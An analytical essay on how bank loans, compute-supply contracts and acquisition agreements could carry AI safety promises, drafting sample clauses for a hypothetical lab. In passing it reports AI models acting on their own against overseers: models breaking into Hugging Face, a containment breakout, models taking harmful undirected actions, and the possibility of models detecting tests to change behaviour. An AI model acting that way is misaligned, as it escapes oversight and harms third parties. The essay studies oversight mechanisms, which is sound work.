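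SpaceX's statement about known problems could cover a model. If its engineers discovered a flaw in Grok, xAI's chatbot, serious enough to threaten the whole company, and SpaceX kept quiet, the statement would be false at the next drawing. If SpaceX told the banks, the statement would be true and the banks would probably still have to lend, because they had agreed that three statements need not be true again at later drawings: that nothing has caused a material adverse effect since the last audited accounts, that there are no serious lawsuits, and a statement on environmental matters. The banks would get a warning but would need another ground for refusing to lend, such as SpaceX being unable to certify that it was solvent.

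The last row of the table suggests how a safety statement might get into loans. Banks routinely ask about spilled chemicals, even when the borrower's business is computing, because cleaning up can cost more than the property is worth. SpaceX had to state that it knew of no conditions or past events involving hazardous materials that could reasonably be expected to lead to a very damaging claim. The example lab could adapt that wording:

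> To the Company's Knowledge, no Company Model has done anything that could reasonably be expected to form the basis of a claim against the Company that would have a material adverse effect.

A bank's lawyers would find this representation familiar, and a lab could often sign it honestly. It leaves out near misses because it covers only harm that somebody could sue over for an enormous sum, but that may be enough for a bank.

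### Anthropic's loans

Anthropic borrows much more than most AI developers, and in October 2026 it filed its financing contracts with its application to list its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 33 exhibits include a credit agreement and a note purchase agreement with the chip designer Broadcom. The text of the two agreements was not available, and the press coverage describes prices and triggers but not any representations, so it is unclear whether Anthropic told its banks or Broadcom anything about the safety of its models.

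Anthropic has a five-year, $15 billion revolving credit agreement with banks led by Morgan Stanley, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Anthropic can draw money, repay it and draw it again. Borrowers under such loans normally repeat their representations at each new drawing, so any safety representation in this agreement could be tested many times over five years.

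The known terms depend on Anthropic's credit rating. The interest margin runs from 0.75 percentage points for an A rating to 1.25 for the lowest investment-grade rating, and the banks would give up their guarantees and security if two of the three main agencies rated the company investment grade. If the loan were fully drawn, a fall from an A rating to the lowest investment grade would cost Anthropic an extra $75 million a year. A safety failure bad enough to damage its credit would therefore raise its borrowing costs, whatever it had promised about safety. A portfolio manager quoted by The Business Times expected the rating to depend on Anthropic's spending commitments, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers, and didn't mention safety. That is one investor's view, but it is consistent with the pattern of the signed loans.

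Under the more unusual Broadcom agreement, Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, but only to cover the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for leased equipment, so Broadcom never hands over any cash. Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest, and those issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract carry 13%. The interest is added to the debt each quarter. On a $1 billion note, first-year interest would be about $93 million at the lower rate and $136 million at the higher.

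The higher rate applies if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune. The name suggests instead that Anthropic would have to break a promise, which could in principle include making a false safety statement. If Anthropic misses the revenue conditions, Broadcom could also convert notes into Anthropic shares at 85% of the market price. Anthropic appears to have blacked out the revenue targets, among other details, in its filings.

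Anthropic would have had difficulty signing an unqualified safety representation. The first risk factor in its prospectus, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions that nobody directed. A representation that this had never happened would have been false when signed. Loans to listed companies often make an exception for whatever the borrower has disclosed in its public filings. Under such an exception, this risk factor would excuse a great deal of model misbehavior.

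### Why a safety event still matters to a bank

In June 2026, export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers, including those in the United States. A bank lending to a company in that position would have wanted to know immediately how much of the company's income came from those models.

Safety representations might not have helped the bank at all. If the borrower had warranted its test results, its monitoring and its compliance with the law, all of those statements could still have been true on the day it switched off the models, because the government had changed its view of the models and the borrower was obeying the law by switching them off. SpaceX's loan does include a forward-looking environmental statement, in which the company said that compliance with current or "reasonably foreseeable future" environmental rules could not be expected to do it serious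 harm. A bank could ask a lab to say the same about AI rules, but in 2026 few labs could say it with any confidence.

Banks more commonly protect themselves against lost income with financial covenants. SpaceX may not let its debt exceed 3.75 times its earnings, or 4.25 times for a year after a large acquisition. The example lab would meet the lower limit with its loan fully drawn at $400 million and annual earnings of $125 million, a ratio of 3.2. If the government forces it to withdraw models that bring in 40% of its earnings, a three-month ban reduces annual earnings to $112.5 million and raises the ratio to about 3.6, which is still allowed. A six-month ban reduces earnings to $100 million and raises the ratio to 4.0, which puts the lab in default even if it has said nothing false.

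A lab would also breach the covenant if its own tests found a dangerous flaw and it voluntarily took the model off the market for six months to fix it, just as it would if the government had stepped in. A lab close to its limit would therefore be tempted to leave the model running. This seems to me the more worrying effect of loans on safety, and it comes from ordinary terms that mention neither AI nor safety. The lab's lawyers should ask for an exception that adds back, up to a cap, the earnings lost when its safety committee orders a withdrawal. Banks accept adjustments to earnings for other one-off events, and they might accept this one if the cap were low, since an unsafe model left on sale could cost them more.

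### AI governance covenants

Lawyers have begun to suggest AI-specific loan terms. In National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026), the law firm Goulston & Storrs advises lenders to consider covenants that require a borrower to maintain reasonable AI governance frameworks, internal controls and risk management policies. It also suggests representations on training data and on "the absence of known model misuse", and a duty to report regulators' inquiries, material model failures, significant data incidents and AI lawsuits. The firm doesn't expect lenders to adopt uniform AI terms in the immediate future, because the right terms depend on the borrower's business. The two signed loans are consistent with that forecast.

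The statement about misuse would cause trouble for any lab with many users. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. On the $33 billion it took in during the first nine months of the year, that is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion of known misuse, though much of it may be other developers training their models on Claude's answers rather than anything dangerous. A lab could instead state that it knows of no misuse that has caused serious injury, or that it has acted on every case its staff confirmed.

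A covenant to maintain "reasonable" governance has the same weakness as the vague policy statements that buyers accept, and a bank that wanted to call a default over it would need expert witnesses. The reporting duty is worth more. It applies whether or not the lab is drawing money, which closes the gap left by the switched-off monitor, and a court can easily tell whether the lab sent a report. For the example lab it might read:

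> The Company shall notify the Agent within five business days after it stops a training run, withdraws a model or disables a monitoring system because of a Safety Incident, or discovers that any monitoring system listed in Annex D has not been operating.

The second half is there because of the forgetful engineer, who had no incident in mind when he switched the monitor off.

The parties then have to decide what happens after the lab reports an incident. If every reported incident were an event of default, the lab would have a strong reason not to look for incidents, and the banks would learn less than they would without a reporting covenant. It seems better to treat a failure to report as the default and leave the incident itself to the financial covenants. The banks could also have the right to ask questions, and perhaps to pause new drawings for 30 days while they wait for answers.

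Confidentiality is harder to protect in a loan than in a sale, because the lenders are a large and changing group. Thirteen banks arranged CoreWeave's loan, and lenders can sell their shares to others. A lab could report the details of a safety problem to one technical adviser, who would tell the lenders only whether it threatened repayment. CoreWeave's loan refers to an "Approved Technical Advisor", but a lab's lenders would need one who understood AI models as well as hardware.

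### When a supplier guarantees the debt

Many of the lenders who finance Anthropic's computing power have less reason than the example lab's banks to ask for any of this. In June 2026, a financing of about $35 billion, known as Big Sky, paid for chips that a special-purpose company owns and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom covers the gap if Anthropic stops paying or the chips resell for too little, according to Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack 71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days*. This support applies to the senior notes, about $30 billion of the total. In Apollo's announcement, the president of Blackstone, which helped arrange the deal, attributed the opportunity to demand for computing power.

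The guarantee gives lenders less reason to investigate safety, as some invented figures show. If Anthropic had a 5% chance of defaulting, and a lender would then lose 40% of its money, the expected loss on a $1 billion loan would be $20 million. It would be worth spending a few million dollars to find out whether the models are safe. If a guarantor covered the whole loss and had only a 1% chance of failing to pay, the expected loss would drop to $200,000. That wouldn't pay for much of a safety review, and the lender would do better to study the guarantor's accounts.

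That calculation assumes the two companies' fortunes are unrelated, which isn't quite right here. Broadcom may hold up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes. In October it backed a second chip financing, of $63 billion, on which it could owe as much as $43 billion once the equipment is running. A safety disaster that ruined Anthropic would hurt Broadcom on the notes, the October financing and the June deal.

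The guarantee in the second deal is also partial. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom makes up the difference between the sale price of the equipment and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. With $50 billion outstanding, the guaranteed floor is $36.25 billion. If the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion unless they recovered more from Anthropic.

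The lenders might well get a poor price for the chips, which are Google's specialised processors. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA noted that these are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. A safety failure that removed Anthropic from the market would remove one of the largest of those customers. So the lenders in the second deal still have some reason to care about safety, as do the holders of the roughly $5 billion of the first deal that Broadcom did not back.

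Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School said, according to UA.News, that supplier guarantees may lower the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system. Broadcom now has far more to lose from a failure at Anthropic than any single lender in these deals, so it has more reason to ask about safety. It is also in a good position to ask, because Anthropic needs its chips. The quarterly notes would give it a regular occasion to have a safety statement repeated. Its known protection is a higher rate when revenue falls short, which would take effect only after customers had left.

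## What compute suppliers obtain

A company that rents out computers it operates has even more leverage over safety than a chip designer like Broadcom, because it can switch the computers off. But in its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, CoreWeave gave up almost every right to do so for safety reasons.

### What OpenAI told CoreWeave

CoreWeave provides "bare metal" machines, on which OpenAI installs and runs its own software, and OpenAI alone is responsible for what happens on them. OpenAI makes nine statements in section 7(a), none of which concerns its models. Four concern US sanctions and export rules. The other five are that OpenAI has authority to sign, that it has identified itself accurately, that its registration details are correct, that the deal breaks no law or other contract, and that it is solvent.

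OpenAI makes these statements "continuously", a stricter standard than in the loans. When the example lab's engineer switched off a monitor in March, the lab made no false statement to its banks until it asked for money in April. If the lab had made the same statement continuously to a compute supplier, it would have been in breach as soon as the monitor was off. A lab that agrees to add a safety statement to this kind of contract should make it only as of a specific date.

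CoreWeave promises OpenAI more than OpenAI promises in return. It states that it has the necessary expertise, that no lawsuit threatens its ability to perform, and that it will comply with agreed security standards and all applicable laws. OpenAI comes closest to a general promise about conduct in section 3(c), where it promises to obey the law and make its users do so.

CoreWeave would also struggle to find out what OpenAI's models were doing. Section 4 bars it from looking at data in OpenAI's environment unless the law requires it to, and the usage statistics it collects must not reveal that data. OpenAI has good reasons for these limits, since its model weights are on CoreWeave's machines. But with these limits, a safety statement from OpenAI would be almost the only safety information CoreWeave could get.

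Section 4(b) is the clause closest to AI safety, but it is probably unrelated to it. It requires OpenAI to take reasonable precautions against causing a "Security Incident" when it does security research on CoreWeave's machines. Testing a model's hacking skills would arguably count as security research, but the contract defines a Security Incident mainly as a leak of the other party's confidential information. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been running on CoreWeave's machines, this part of the contract would not have required OpenAI to tell CoreWeave unless CoreWeave's own secrets or systems were affected. OpenAI must, however, warn CoreWeave in writing if it expects to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months.

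### When CoreWeave may cut OpenAI off

Section 2(d) forbids CoreWeave to suspend the service "at any time for any reason", apart from a short list of exceptions:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires CoreWeave to suspend
- a binding demand from a regulator that oversees CoreWeave or its affiliates
- an outage that both companies have agreed on
- an event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as a war or a power failure
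- OpenAI's failure to pay undisputed fees, under section 11(a)
- a request from OpenAI itself

These exceptions are narrow. If California won a court order telling OpenAI to stop training a model, CoreWeave probably could not suspend the service on that basis, because the order would be addressed to OpenAI. Even when a court orders CoreWeave to act, CoreWeave must help OpenAI challenge the order if OpenAI wants to, and must restore the service as soon as it can.

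The list also has no exception for an attack on CoreWeave's own network. If an OpenAI model tried to break into the systems that run the data centre, CoreWeave would have to argue that the attack was an event beyond its control, or rely on its duty under section 4(h) to secure the service "in consultation with" OpenAI. In practice its engineers would surely disconnect the machines before the legal question was settled, but CoreWeave would be taking a legal risk by doing so.

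Terminating the contract is even harder for CoreWeave. Normally either company can end it over a material breach that the other fails to cure in time, but Section 9(c) removes CoreWeave's right to do so for the breaches most relevant here. If OpenAI or its users use the service unlawfully or violate CoreWeave's acceptable use policy (its list of forbidden uses), CoreWeave may not terminate, and its "sole remedy" is an indemnity from OpenAI. Section 3(a) similarly makes a serious violation of most of the contract's policies a material breach but leaves out the acceptable use policy.

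CoreWeave redacted the list of claims that OpenAI's indemnity covers in section 9(b) before filing the contract, but section 8 shows part of it. That section caps the companies' liability to each other at an undisclosed amount, with an exception for OpenAI's indemnity for "use of the service in an unlawful manner or violation of the AUP" (acceptable use policy). OpenAI's liability for those claims is therefore unlimited, and it includes indirect losses, such as lost revenue, which the contract otherwise excludes.

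If criminals used an OpenAI model on CoreWeave's machines to write software that shut down a hospital, and the hospital sued CoreWeave for $50 million, the indemnity would require OpenAI to defend the claim and pay whatever the court awarded. But it covers only claims by third parties, and CoreWeave has no other remedy. If the publicity also drove away customers worth $5 million a year, CoreWeave would bear that loss itself. Even if this happened every month, CoreWeave would have to keep the machines running.

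CoreWeave may still have one route to termination. If OpenAI ran a hacking test without proper precautions and the model stole CoreWeave's secrets, OpenAI would breach its security obligations. Section 9(c) does not mention those obligations, and it preserves each company's right to terminate on other grounds. OpenAI would reply that the theft also violated the acceptable use policy, so the indemnity was the only remedy. Neither reading is obviously wrong. Even if CoreWeave won, it would have to keep providing the service for a further period, whose length it also redacted.

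CoreWeave's lenders probably welcome these terms, since they depend on OpenAI's payments arriving whatever its models do.

### How Meta's contract differs

Meta signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* in December 2023, when CoreWeave was a much smaller company. The agreement reads more like a supplier's standard form. In one clause, Meta promises that its data will not "cause us to violate any law", where "us" looks like a leftover from a template.

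| Subject | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about how models behave | None | None directly, but Meta warrants that its data and the use of it will not break the law or the acceptable use policy |
| Suspension for security reasons | Not on the list | At CoreWeave's sole discretion, to protect its own or its suppliers' systems |
| Termination for violating the acceptable use policy | Ruled out | Possible if the breach is material and Meta does not cure it |
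| Which version of the policy applies | The one attached to the contract | Arguably whichever one is on CoreWeave's website |
| Indemnity from the customer | No cap for unlawful use or policy violations; list of claims blacked out | No cap; list of claims blacked out |

Meta's warranty about its data arguably covers any model it trains on CoreWeave's machines, because the contract defines that data to include any files Meta creates on the service, and a trained model is a file. If so, Meta has warranted that it will not use those models unlawfully. The warranty has no knowledge or materiality qualifier, and it comes closer to a safety representation than anything OpenAI gave. But it covers only unlawful or forbidden use, so a model could be very dangerous without making the warranty false.

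The acceptable use policy's prohibitions would matter a great deal here, but CoreWeave filed both contracts without the policy's text. The applicable version also matters. If the Meta contract refers to whatever version is on the website, CoreWeave could add a ban on, for example, training models that fail a weapons test, and Meta would have to argue that it never agreed to the change. OpenAI avoided this problem by fixing the policy's text at signing.

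CoreWeave can also afford to terminate Meta's contract, because if it does so over a breach, Meta owes all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earns by reselling the capacity.

Two contracts are too few to establish a trend, but the later one gives CoreWeave fewer rights over safety. OpenAI had the bargaining power of a very large customer, and other large developers will probably ask for the same terms.

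### "Harm humanity"

A year after the OpenAI contract, Elon Musk described a much stronger right. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. In a reply on X, Musk wrote that SpaceX had kept the right to take its machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Fortune's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract included it. A day later, NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) wrote that the contract "allegedly includes" a "Humanity Clause". The name seems to have come from the press, and a post on X is weak evidence of what a contract contains. If the SpaceX contract has an entire-agreement clause, as CoreWeave's does, the post would normally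 add nothing to it.

The public could not check this because SpaceX did not attach the contract to its prospectus. On May 29, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Companies can usually keep ordinary commercial contracts private unless their business depends substantially on them.

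The prospectus did describe a way out that needs no finding about harm, which is the right of either company to leave on 90 days' notice. The two companies' accounts of how long the deal lasts have since diverged:

| When | Whose account | Size and length | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20, 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side |
| May 28 | Musk, on X | A 180-day lease | 90 days' notice "thereafter" |
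| September | Anthropic's confidential prospectus | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Mostly on 90 days' notice |
| October and November | Anthropic's public prospectus | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

Musk gave his account while SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back" if computing power became scarce, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. The filing had not mentioned six months. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that under the filing's terms Anthropic had committed to at most about $3.8 billion, or three months' fees. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* put the maximum under Musk's terms at $7.5 billion, against a headline figure of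 $45 billion.

The two accounts are consistent if neither company could give notice during the first 90 days, because 90 days' notice after that would make the minimum term 180 days. Anthropic's later filing describes an arrangement like this. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, the companies enlarged the deal through further agreements and amendments between May and October, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, in December 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) estimates that the agreements would finish around the end of April and the end of June 2027 if either side gave notice as soon as the fixed periods ended. Nobody had reported such notice by mid-November.

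A right to reclaim the machines over harm to humanity would matter most now, during the fixed periods, because SpaceX has no other quick exit. From the spring of 2027 it would mainly let SpaceX act in less than 90 days. Either way, SpaceX would have to persuade a court that Anthropic's AI had harmed humanity, or that the contract left the decision to SpaceX. Musk has used similar language loosely. In February he accused Claude of hating white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil". By that standard, a supplier could reclaim the machines because it disliked a chatbot's answers.

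### Commitments that leave little room to leave

Anthropic cannot easily cancel most of its other compute contracts. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, and must pay the difference if it spends less. Mint's *Explained* reports that the contract cannot be cancelled unless Amazon materially breaches it. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports similar terms for at least $111.1 billion with Google through July 2033 and $31.4 billion with Microsoft through May 2033. Anthropic also leases about $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related equipment, and neither party can cancel the lease unless there is a default.

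These terms make it expensive for Anthropic to stop for safety reasons. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimums would come to about $2.6 billion a month if paid in equal monthly instalments. Leaving all that capacity idle for six months would waste more than $15 billion.

A developer worried about a new model would stop training it but go on serving customers with older ones, so spending minimums would probably cost it much less than if it withdrew all its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, so a pause in training might free up to $10 billion of capacity over six months. Anthropic says it has more customers than it can serve, so it could sell much of that capacity. If the contracts measure spending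 over several years, it might also make up a shortfall later.

A supplier has financial reasons not to end a contract. If Amazon ended its contract with Anthropic over a safety failure, it would give up most of $110 billion in revenue. Amazon has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, holds $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, and resells its models. The published grounds for ending the contract do not include a safety failure at Anthropic. Amazon may still be able to suspend part of the service, because cloud suppliers often reserve the right to do so for misuse. The standard customer agreement from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers responsible for what their end users do. But Anthropic, having committed $110 billion, will have negotiated its own terms, which may resemble OpenAI's with CoreWeave.

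### Should a supplier have a veto?

There is a case for letting compute suppliers cut off a developer on safety grounds. A frontier training run needs a very large number of chips in a few places, and whoever operates them can stop the run in minutes, while a regulator or court might need weeks. The supplier is also outside the developer's management, so it doesn't share the pressure to release a model on time. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Fortune that whoever controls the data centre controls the use of AI at the moment. If a developer's board ignored its safety staff, the supplier might be the only outsider able to act immediately.

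The main objection is that the supplier may be a competitor. SpaceX's Grok models compete with Claude, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop models too. A rival could use a vague safety right to cripple its customer's product launch or to raise the price. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could end the contract and offer Anthropic a new one at two to three times the price, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). At full capacity that would mean an extra $3.1 billion to $6.2 billion a month. Musk answered that the exit right exposes SpaceX too, since it would lose revenue if computing power became cheap. That is true, but a developer that loses its machines in a shortage could also lose its customers.

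Palihapitiya's scenario relies on the ordinary 90-day exit and doesn't require a safety clause. This weakens the objection, at least for contracts that already have such an exit, because a supplier could pressure its customer more easily with that exit than with a dispute over harm to humanity.

The opposite worry, that a supplier earning a lot from a developer may never use its veto, seems at least as serious. One customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. Musk might overreact to an answer he found offensive and still overlook a real danger that was profitable. Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Fortune,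 gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and said the doubt was less about the provision than about who was running it.

Switching off the machines can also do harm. Customers, perhaps including hospitals and power companies, lose the service, and the developer may lose the monitoring software that runs on the same machines. A developer with several suppliers could move the dangerous model elsewhere. A good clause would have to let the supplier stop a particular activity without giving it control of the whole company.

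### A trigger for the example lab

SpaceX's contract with Google is a useful model, though it does not concern safety. SpaceX had to deliver about 110,000 chips by September 30, 2026. If it failed, it had another month to do so, after which Google could terminate or take fewer chips for a lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A missed delivery is easy to check, SpaceX gets time to fix it, and Google can choose a remedy short of termination.

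A safety trigger needs one more element, because the two sides may disagree about the facts and the supplier may be a rival. The example lab and its compute supplier could agree on this:

> If a Company Model running on the Supplier's machines accesses a computer system without the owner's permission, the Company shall stop the run and notify the Supplier within 24 hours after the Company's staff or monitoring system detects the access. The Company shall correct the cause within 30 days after detection. If the Supplier believes that the Company has not corrected the cause, it may ask the Examiner named in Annex E to decide, within 10 business days, whether the access occurred and whether the cause remains. If the Examiner answers yes to both questions, the Supplier may suspend the Company's training runs, but not its service to customers, until the Examiner finds that the Company has corrected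 the cause. After 90 days of suspension, the Supplier may terminate this Agreement. If a model is attacking a network from the Supplier's machines, the Supplier may disconnect those machines for up to 72 hours without asking the Examiner.

The event is narrower than the Safety Incident in the lab's sale contract because a supplier can usually tell from network logs whether a model entered another company's server, but has little basis for judging whether it gave someone dangerous biological advice. The trigger is also the failure to fix the cause of the access, not the access itself. As with reporting duties in loans, the lab's staff should not have a reason to avoid looking for escapes.

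Real events suggest the clause would work about as intended. The breach of Hugging Face would have counted under the clause, and OpenAI would have had to notify its supplier within a day and repair its test environment within 30 days. OpenAI's September 2026 breakout probably would not have counted, because the model only sent questions to a public chatbot. Even if it had counted, OpenAI strengthened its containment well before the repair deadline, so its supplier could not have suspended anything.

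The clause would work less well for the example lab's June incident, when an engineer closed the alert by mistake. The monitoring system had detected the access, so the lab would have breached its duty to notify the supplier within a day, but neither company would have known about the breach until the lawsuit the following March. The Examiner could then check whether the gap was still open. To catch such cases earlier, the supplier could ask the lab for a yearly report on the top-priority alerts its staff had closed.

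The Examiner should be a technical evaluator that both companies choose at signing, with two substitutes in case it is busy or has a conflict of interest. Buyers and sellers of companies have long used independent accountants to settle disputes over the final price in much the same way. Few organisations can do the Examiner's work, and most of them earn money from AI developers, so the parties could exclude any evaluator that had worked for either of them, or for a direct competitor, in the previous year. The Examiner would read the lab's logs in confidence and give the supplier only its two answers, so a rival could not use a dispute to learn how the lab trains its models.

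Paragraph 5 gives the supplier the same power that CoreWeave has over Meta's service but not over OpenAI's. The 72-hour limit stops the supplier from using that power to bypass the Examiner.

The contract must also settle who pays during a suspension. If the lab stops paying, the supplier loses money by suspending service and probably won't do it. If the lab keeps paying and the supplier can also rent the machines to somebody else, the supplier profits from every dispute. Suppose the lab pays $6 million a month for its training capacity and the market price has since risen to $15 million. Subtracting the supplier's new rental income from the lab's bill, as in the Meta contract, would leave the lab owing nothing but the supplier $9 million a month better off. The parties could send any surplus to a charity named in the contract. They should also bar the supplier from using the machines for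 its own models until a year after the suspension or termination.

None of this would matter much if the supplier could leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. The trigger takes about 134 days to reach termination (30 to fix the cause, about 14 for the Examiner and 90 of suspension), so a supplier that wanted its machines back would send the notice instead. The lab should therefore offer the safety trigger in exchange for the supplier giving up its right to leave without cause, or at least agreeing to a year's notice. A supplier that is really worried about dangerous models would gain a faster way to stop one, because it could suspend training after about 44 days and disconnect an attacking machine at once.

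## Caps, escrows and insurance when a safety statement proves false

A buyer that discovers a false safety statement after acquiring an AI lab can usually recover only money, whereas a compute supplier that discovers one from a customer can stop the service. The amount the buyer recovers depends on a few terms that the two sides mostly negotiate without AI in mind, and some common combinations leave the buyer bearing nearly all of the loss.

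### What the sellers owe

The basic protection is the general indemnity, the sellers' promise to reimburse the buyer for losses from any false statement in the contract. Most contracts screen out small claims. If the buyer of the example lab loses $6 million, the sellers owe $1 million under a $5 million deductible, but the full $6 million under a $5 million "tipping" threshold. Fasken reports that 32% of the 2025 deals in SRS Acquiom's latest study had a deductible, 40% a tipping threshold and 28% neither.

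The buyer must claim before the survival period ends, and the sellers pay no more than the cap, though nearly every contract makes an exception for fraud. Collecting the money can be hard because the lab may have dozens of shareholders, some of whom will have spent their share of the price. The buyer therefore often asks for an escrow, in which a neutral agent holds part of the price for a fixed time in case of claims.

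These terms differ greatly when the buyer takes out representations and warranties insurance, which pays when a seller's statements in an acquisition agreement prove false. The caps and survival periods below come from Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026), which covers more than 160 private deals signed in 2025 and the first half of 2026. The escrow figures are the SRS Acquiom medians for 2025 that Fasken reports.

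| Median term | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on what the sellers owe | 10% of the price | 0.3% of the price |
| Escrow for claims | 10% of the price | 0.5% of the price |
| Survival period | 15 months | 12 months |

On a $1 billion sale, insurance reduces the median cap on the seller's liability from $100 million to $3 million. Many sellers in insured deals owe nothing, because the sellers' statements survived closing in only 43% of the insured deals in SRS Acquiom's study. Buyers offer insurance to make their bids more attractive to sellers. About 62% of the deals in Seyfarth's survey had insurance, up from 53% a year earlier.

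Cover costs more in North America than in Britain. Marsh's *Transactional risk insurance map* (2026) puts the premium in the United States and Canada at 3.0% to 3.7% of the amount insured, so $100 million of cover costs $3.0 million to $3.7 million. The insurer pays only for losses above a retention, which is similar to a deductible. Marsh puts the retention at 0.5% to 0.75%, normally measured against the price of the company. In Britain, where deal lawyers call the product warranty and indemnity insurance, the premium is 0.4% to 1.2%.

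A special indemnity covers one named risk, such as an unfinished investigation that the lab listed in its disclosure schedule. It usually has its own cap and no deductible. The law firm Reed Smith recommends special indemnities for harm that a target's AI causes because of conduct before closing, with higher caps and a separate escrow lasting 18 to 24 months. It also suggests that the target state that its models contain no mechanism, even an accidental one, likely to detect tests and change the model's behaviour. No lab could honestly sign that without a qualifier, because testers often fail to find such mechanisms. But the sellers could agree to pay for the loss, up to a limit, if one were found later.

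### A $180 million loss

Suppose the buyer pays $1 billion for the example lab. The contract states that Annex B lists every test of how Model 4.2 responds to requests for help with biological weapons. Six months after closing, the buyer finds that the annex left out two tests with bad results from before the sale. It withdraws the model, retrains it and refunds customers, at a total cost of $180 million. Assume that the buyer can prove that the statement was false and prove its loss, and that nobody committed fraud.

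In scenario A the sellers' statements expired at closing, and the buyer has a $100 million insurance policy with a $5 million retention. In scenario B the buyer's policy excludes AI, and the sellers agreed to pay up to $5 million for false statements, with no deductible. In scenario C the policy also excludes AI, and the sellers left $60 million in escrow in place of the general indemnity.

| Scenario | Insurer pays | Sellers pay | Buyer bears |
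|---|---|---|---|
| A: insurance covers AI | $100 million | Nothing | $80 million |
| B: insurance excludes AI, sellers' cap is $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | $175 million |
| C: insurance excludes AI, $60 million escrow | Nothing | $60 million | $120 million |

The $80 million the buyer bears in scenario A is the $5 million retention plus the $75 million by which the loss exceeds the policy. At Marsh's rates, the buyer could have bought another $75 million of cover for at most $2.8 million, though extra cover would not have helped in scenario B.

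If the buyer had skipped insurance and signed Seyfarth's median uninsured terms, the sellers would have owed up to $100 million and the buyer would have borne $80 million, the same as in scenario A. Scenario B is bad because it combines the low cap of an insured deal with a policy that excludes the main risk. This can easily happen if the two sides settle the cap early and the insurer sends its exclusions a few days before signing.

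The buyer can guard against this by linking the two:

> The Sellers' liability for false statements is limited to $5 million. If the Policy excludes loss from a false Safety Statement, their liability for that loss is instead limited to $100 million, and the Buyer may keep $60 million of the price in escrow for 24 months.

Sellers will resist, since the point of insurance was a quick and final exit. But the difference in average cost may be small. If the buyer thinks there is a 4% chance of this $180 million loss, its average cost is $3.2 million in scenario A, $7.0 million in B and $4.8 million in C. An AI exclusion therefore costs the buyer about $3.8 million on average, and it could ask for a price cut of that size instead of an escrow. A buyer that could not survive a $175 million loss should still prefer the escrow.

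Seyfarth's median escrow for uninsured deals lasts 12 months. That would have been enough here, because the buyer found the tests after six months, but it would be too short for a fault that emerges in the second year. The contract should also keep the money in escrow while a claim is pending, since Dura Medic's buyers waited almost six years after their claim notice for a ruling.

Insurers paid Marsh's clients nearly $650 million in 2025, mostly on a small number of large claims, according to *Marsh Report Highlights Rising Transactional Risk Claims Activity in 2025* (2026). The $100 million claim in scenario A would be more than 15% of that total, so it would be unusually large but believable.

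### How underwriters treat AI

Before an insurer offers a policy, its underwriters read the buyer's reports on the target and ask their own questions. In an article on AI in deal insurance, Fasken expects them to look closely at how a target's models perform. If the target cannot show clear testing procedures and performance benchmarks, the insurer may be reluctant to cover claims about inaccurate output or unexpected behaviour. The records that help a lab sign its statements would also make it easier for an insurer to cover them.

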